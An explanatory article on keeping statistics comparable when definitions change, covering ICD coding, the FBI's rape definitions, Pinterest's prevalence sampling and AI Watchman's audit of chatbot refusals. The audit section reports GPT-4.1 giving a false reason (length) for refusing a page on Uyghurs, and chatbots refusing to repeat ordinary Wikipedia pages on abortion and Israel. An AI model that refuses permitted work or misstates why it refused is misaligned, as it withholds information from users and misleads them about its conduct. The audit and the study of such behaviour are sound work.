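| Presenile dementia, ninth revision | 11,877 | 15,672 |
| Approximate ratio | 1.55 | 1.69 |

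Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio could reach 1.8 or 1.9 on deaths from 1999. Multiplying the 1998 count of Alzheimer's deaths by the 1996 ratio gives about 35,300, while adding the two categories gives about 38,400. The gap of 3,100 would appear in 1999 as a rise of almost 9%, even if neither people's health nor doctors' habits had changed that year. This gap arose even though the sample had nearly two million records and came from only two or three years before the switch. On a social platform, slang and news can change the mix of violations within weeks.

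### The FBI's two counts of rape

For more than 80 years, the FBI's crime statistics defined rape as "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". A revised definition took effect in 2013. It covers victims of either sex and more kinds of penetration, and it requires a lack of consent rather than the use of force.

The FBI's *Rape addendum* estimates the effect of the new definition using data from police agencies that already reported each incident in detail. Their 2013 records contained 26,994 offences under the old definition and 38,250 under the new one, a ratio of 1.417. The reporting system had always recorded the additional offences under separate codes, so nobody had to reread the case files.

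The FBI then published national estimates under both definitions. The figures below come from its *Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate per 100,000 Inhabitants*.

| Year | Old definition | Revised definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85,141 | – | – |
| 2013 | 82,109 | 113,695 | 1.38 |
| 2015 | 91,261 | 126,134 | 1.38 |
| 2017 | 99,708 | 135,666 | 1.36 |
| 2019 | 98,213 | 139,815 | 1.42 |

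Someone who joined the 2012 figure to the 2013 figure under the revised definition would report that rapes had risen by a third. But the 2013 figure under the old definition was about 4% lower than the 2012 figure.

The ratio looks steady enough for linking partly because of how the figures were estimated. According to the GSA's *Indicator 5.2.1*, a US government page on the data, each police agency reported under only one definition. The FBI estimated the other figure by scaling the report up or down, using proportions from the agencies with detailed records. The two columns are therefore not independent counts, and the detailed records came from only about a third of agencies, which were not a representative sample. Labelling the same cases under both definitions would have shown how the ratio varied from place to place.

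Keeping counts under two definitions can also lead to errors. In 2024 the FBI discovered that its public data website had been adding together the rape counts under the old and new definitions. The Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) relays a notice that puts the excess at 455,040 offences between 2017 and 2023. The website had shown a 14% rise over that period, but the corrected counts fell by 8%.

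The FBI has since moved its totals for violent crime, which include rape, to the revised definition from 2013 onwards. Totals for 2005 to 2012 still use the old one, according to the FBI's *"Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2024" Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). This moves the break in the series back to 2012–13. In the figures published for 2019, violent crime fell by 4.0% from 2012 to 2013 under the old definition, but by only 1.4% if the 2013 total uses the revised one. The change of definition hides most of the fall, and the break is small enough to miss on a chart.

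### Pinterest's daily prevalence system

Official statisticians work with slow sources, such as death certificates and police reports, and may change a definition only once in a decade or more. Pinterest measures prevalence every day under policies that can change at any time. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe has run for more than a year, and its design makes it unusually easy to restate earlier figures under a new definition.

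Each day, the system gives every item that anyone saw a weight,

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the item's number of views, $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that gives every item some chance of selection. An item without a score, such as a new upload, can receive the day's median score. For each item, the program draws a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, calculates $-\log(U_j)/w_j$ and keeps the items with the smallest results. Heavier items are more likely to get in, and the program can do this in one pass without holding tens of millions of items in memory.

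This sample contains far too many risky items, so the estimate has to correct for it. If $p_i$ is the chance of drawing item $i$, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Because $p_i$ is roughly proportional to views times risk, the views cancel and each item counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. Take an invented sample of 1,000 items, with 20 violations that all have a score of 0.5 and 980 acceptable items that all have a score of 0.02. The violations count twice each and the others 50 times each, so the estimate is 40/49,040, or 0.08%, although 2% of the sample is violating.

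Pinterest uses a language model's labels for a measurement only if the model and its prompt match expert labels almost as well as a majority vote of three human reviewers does.

Pinterest publishes each estimate with a 95% confidence interval, $\hat\theta \pm 1.96$ standard errors. It averages the results over seven days and alerts staff when the weekly figure moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, that threshold is typically 5% to 6.5% of the average prevalence. The invented exemption for budget debates, which lowered prevalence from 0.10% to 0.06%, would easily set off the alert, but so would a real improvement of the same size. An illustrative chart in the paper marks policy updates and model launches on the trend line, which helps staff see where to look but doesn't show how much of the movement a policy update caused.

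Pinterest can relabel old samples under a new policy because each run saves the items, their weights and the labels, along with the versions of the prompt, policy and model. Dobi and colleagues write that Pinterest also periodically backfills labels "for comparability". Views and weights don't depend on the policy, so a backfill only has to replace the old labels $Y_i$ in the formula. Every item had a chance of selection, so the stored samples cover content that nobody considered a violation at the time. Relabeling them can therefore measure the effect of a new ban as well as an exemption.

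New bans are still harder to measure. If the edit in the example bans just one of the 980 low-risk items, that item counts 50 times and the estimate rises from 0.08% to 0.18%. A backfilled estimate may therefore depend on a few items that the old safety models scored as low-risk, and its interval may be wide. Pinterest's dashboards flag days on which a few heavily weighted items dominate the estimate, and the company can draw larger samples or pool the results by week.

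The amount of relabelling is manageable. At 50,000 labels a day, a year of samples contains about 18 million items. A system that labels a million items a day could relabel the whole year in 18 days at full capacity, or one day from each week in less than three. Dobi and colleagues don't say how often Pinterest runs a backfill or how far back it goes. Pinterest also keeps its samples for a limited time, and once it deletes them, it can only apply a ratio or mark a break in the series.

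Providers update their language models, so Pinterest fixes the model version where possible. If a provider withdraws the old version, a backfill changes the labeller as well as the policy, which could have a large effect on measured prevalence. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single human reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer. If one model caught 70% of violations and its successor 88%, measured prevalence would rise by about a quarter, ignoring any difference in false alarms.

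When Pinterest replaces the model that produces risk scores, it estimates prevalence with both the old and new scores and confirms that the results agree. The same comparison would work for a change of labeller.

### Keeping an old definition as a yardstick

An overlap has to end unless the company keeps the old definition permanently. The main reason to keep it is that the same company usually edits the policy and reports the violation rate, so it can lower its own rate by permitting more. Policy changes don't affect a rate that uses a fixed definition.

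Applying a fixed definition throughout a series can also show how a policy change affected what people post. Suppose a platform starts to allow a kind of insult it used to ban, and people respond by posting twice as many. The increase will appear in the series only if posts are still labelled under the old rule, because the new one no longer counts those insults as violations.

The case against a fixed test is that it becomes less useful over time. Its prompts become too easy, as those in OpenAI's standard test of disallowed content did by 2025. Language also changes. In Britain "gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult, and a test written before that change covers only the older meaning.

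*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fixed hate-speech benchmarks predict how well models cope with such changes. It ranked 20 models, including GPT-4o and several much smaller ones, on four fixed benchmarks and on two tests that involve time. One of these tests uses Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and scores each year separately. The other has 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, where the second sentence contains a recent word or expression such as "doomscrolling".

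A high rank on the fixed benchmarks didn't predict a high rank on the Reddit test or the new-word test. Correlations with the fixed benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to −0.28 for the Reddit test and from −0.31 to +0.19 for the new-word test. The fixed benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks are unreliable predictors over time.

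That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With only 20 models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.4 for its 90% interval to exclude zero, and none of the eight correlations is that high. The Reddit posts also come from a dataset on online attacks in Singapore, so a model could rank differently on them because of the place rather than the date.

The yearly F1 scores are also hard to compare because F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if a model catches the same share of them and makes false alarms at the same rate. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Over the same period, hateful posts seem to have fallen from about half of the data to about 30%, judging by the scores of FLAN-T5-small, a small model that never correctly identified a hateful post. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 0.63.

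The sentence pairs are better evidence that new words matter, because both sentences in a pair mean the same thing. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of them, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. Some of those changes may be ordinary sensitivity to wording, since the experiment had no comparison group in which one familiar word replaced another.

Most of these objections apply to fixed items, though, and a definition can stay the same while the items change. "An attack on people because of their religion" can cover an insult newer than the rule, provided that the labeller knows the insult. If a company draws a new sample of posts every month and labels it under the old rule, the sample contains current slang and doesn't become easier with age. The guideline's list of slurs and the labeller's knowledge of the language still need updating, and each update needs its own check on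 a sample labelled with and without it.

Labelling fresh items under an old definition doesn't help if the definition misses new harms. A policy written before fake nude images were common may not cover them, so a company could report a falling violation rate under that policy while such images spread. Old rules can also reflect judgements that people have good reason to abandon. The FBI's old definition of rape, for example, left out male victims.

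It is sensible to report rates under both the current definition and a fixed, older one. The current definition shows how often people encounter what the company now forbids, and the fixed one shows whether the content it covers has become more or less common. When the two rates diverge, readers know that the edit matters and can ask which items account for the gap. Pinterest's design would allow this with a second verdict on each sampled item, though applying the older definition to part of each week's sample might be enough. Because both rates come from the same items, chance differences between samples can't explain the gap.

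The definition used for comparisons over time doesn't have to be permanent. The United States used the ninth revision of the ICD for 20 years, then replaced it after coding the same deaths under both the old and new revisions. A company could commit to one definition for five years, for example, then announce the replacement in advance and publish results under both definitions for a year. The commitment matters more than the exact length, because a company that can change the definition whenever it likes will be tempted to do so after a bad quarter. An outside body could hold the definition and label the samples if the company gave it access.

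### An outside audit of chatbot refusals

Researchers outside a company can also maintain their own consistent measure. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, an audit that tracks which subjects chatbots refuse to write about. It covers 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, plus 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web.

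For these topics, the researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each so that later edits can't affect the results. About every two weeks, the program prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page word for word. It also gives DeepSeek a Chinese translation, and separately runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool. It counts an answer as a refusal if it contains an error code or a listed phrase, such as "I can't repeat".

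Between July and September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Dai and colleagues say the lower rate confirms OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 in only 5.2%. If those shares apply to the same runs, the refusal rates for other reasons are nearly the same, at about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. A model's stated reason isn't always the real one, though. GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China too long to repeat, but it repeated more than 380 longer pages. GPT-5 also offers a summary or a version with parts removed more often, and AI Watchman counts only explicit refusals in the rate.

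The audit found two sudden changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. Both percentages are based on very few pages, and the abortion figure came from only two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

To check for chance variation, Dai and colleagues repeated some of the abortion prompts 100 times with GPT-4.1. The model explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused the control, a page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular audit had never recorded a refusal for that page.

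These repeats show that the refusals in September weren't a fluke. They are weaker evidence that anything had changed, because nobody had repeated the same prompts 100 times in July. The earlier single runs add a little evidence of a change. If a page had always had a 75% chance of refusal, four runs in a row without one would happen only about once in 250 times, assuming independent runs. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased.

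AI Watchman can't establish whether OpenAI changed its policy. The audit uses the same pages and request each time, which rules out changes in what users ask. But it doesn't control the model, its filters or the hidden instructions that may accompany a request, and any of these can change without a new policy. Dai and colleagues point out that Texas was about to pass a law against abortion pills at the time, and that the war in Gaza was in the news in August. They also acknowledge that the shifts could be due to randomness or other updates to the system. GPT-5 and the moderation tool didn't become stricter on Israel when GPT-4.1 did, which makes a company-wide policy change less likely, though OpenAI could have been testing one on a single model.

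The method of measuring refusals also changed. From 15 August, the program shortened pages and tried again after a refusal that mentioned length, and GPT-5 needed a new list of refusal phrases. The retries can only lower the refusal count, so they don't explain the rise for Israel, but they make rates from before and after that date harder to compare. Dai and colleagues could remove this problem by applying one set of counting rules to all the stored answers and leaving out the retries.

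More repetition would help the audit separate real changes from chance. Weekly runs for a year would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300 in fees, and repeating every prompt could multiply that by 100. Repeating only the pages that change would be much cheaper. One full run of GPT-4.1 costs about $55, so 100 repeats of an average-length page would cost less than $2. The researchers would also need to repeat a fixed set of control pages in every run to have a baseline before the next jump.

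To tell a policy change from a model change, outsiders need information or access from the company, such as a dated record of policy edits or a model version that it promises not to alter. If refusals rose on the unaltered model, the cause would have to be a change in the filters or instructions around it. The cause may not matter to a student who asks about the history of abortion and is refused, and AI Watchman records the refusal either way.
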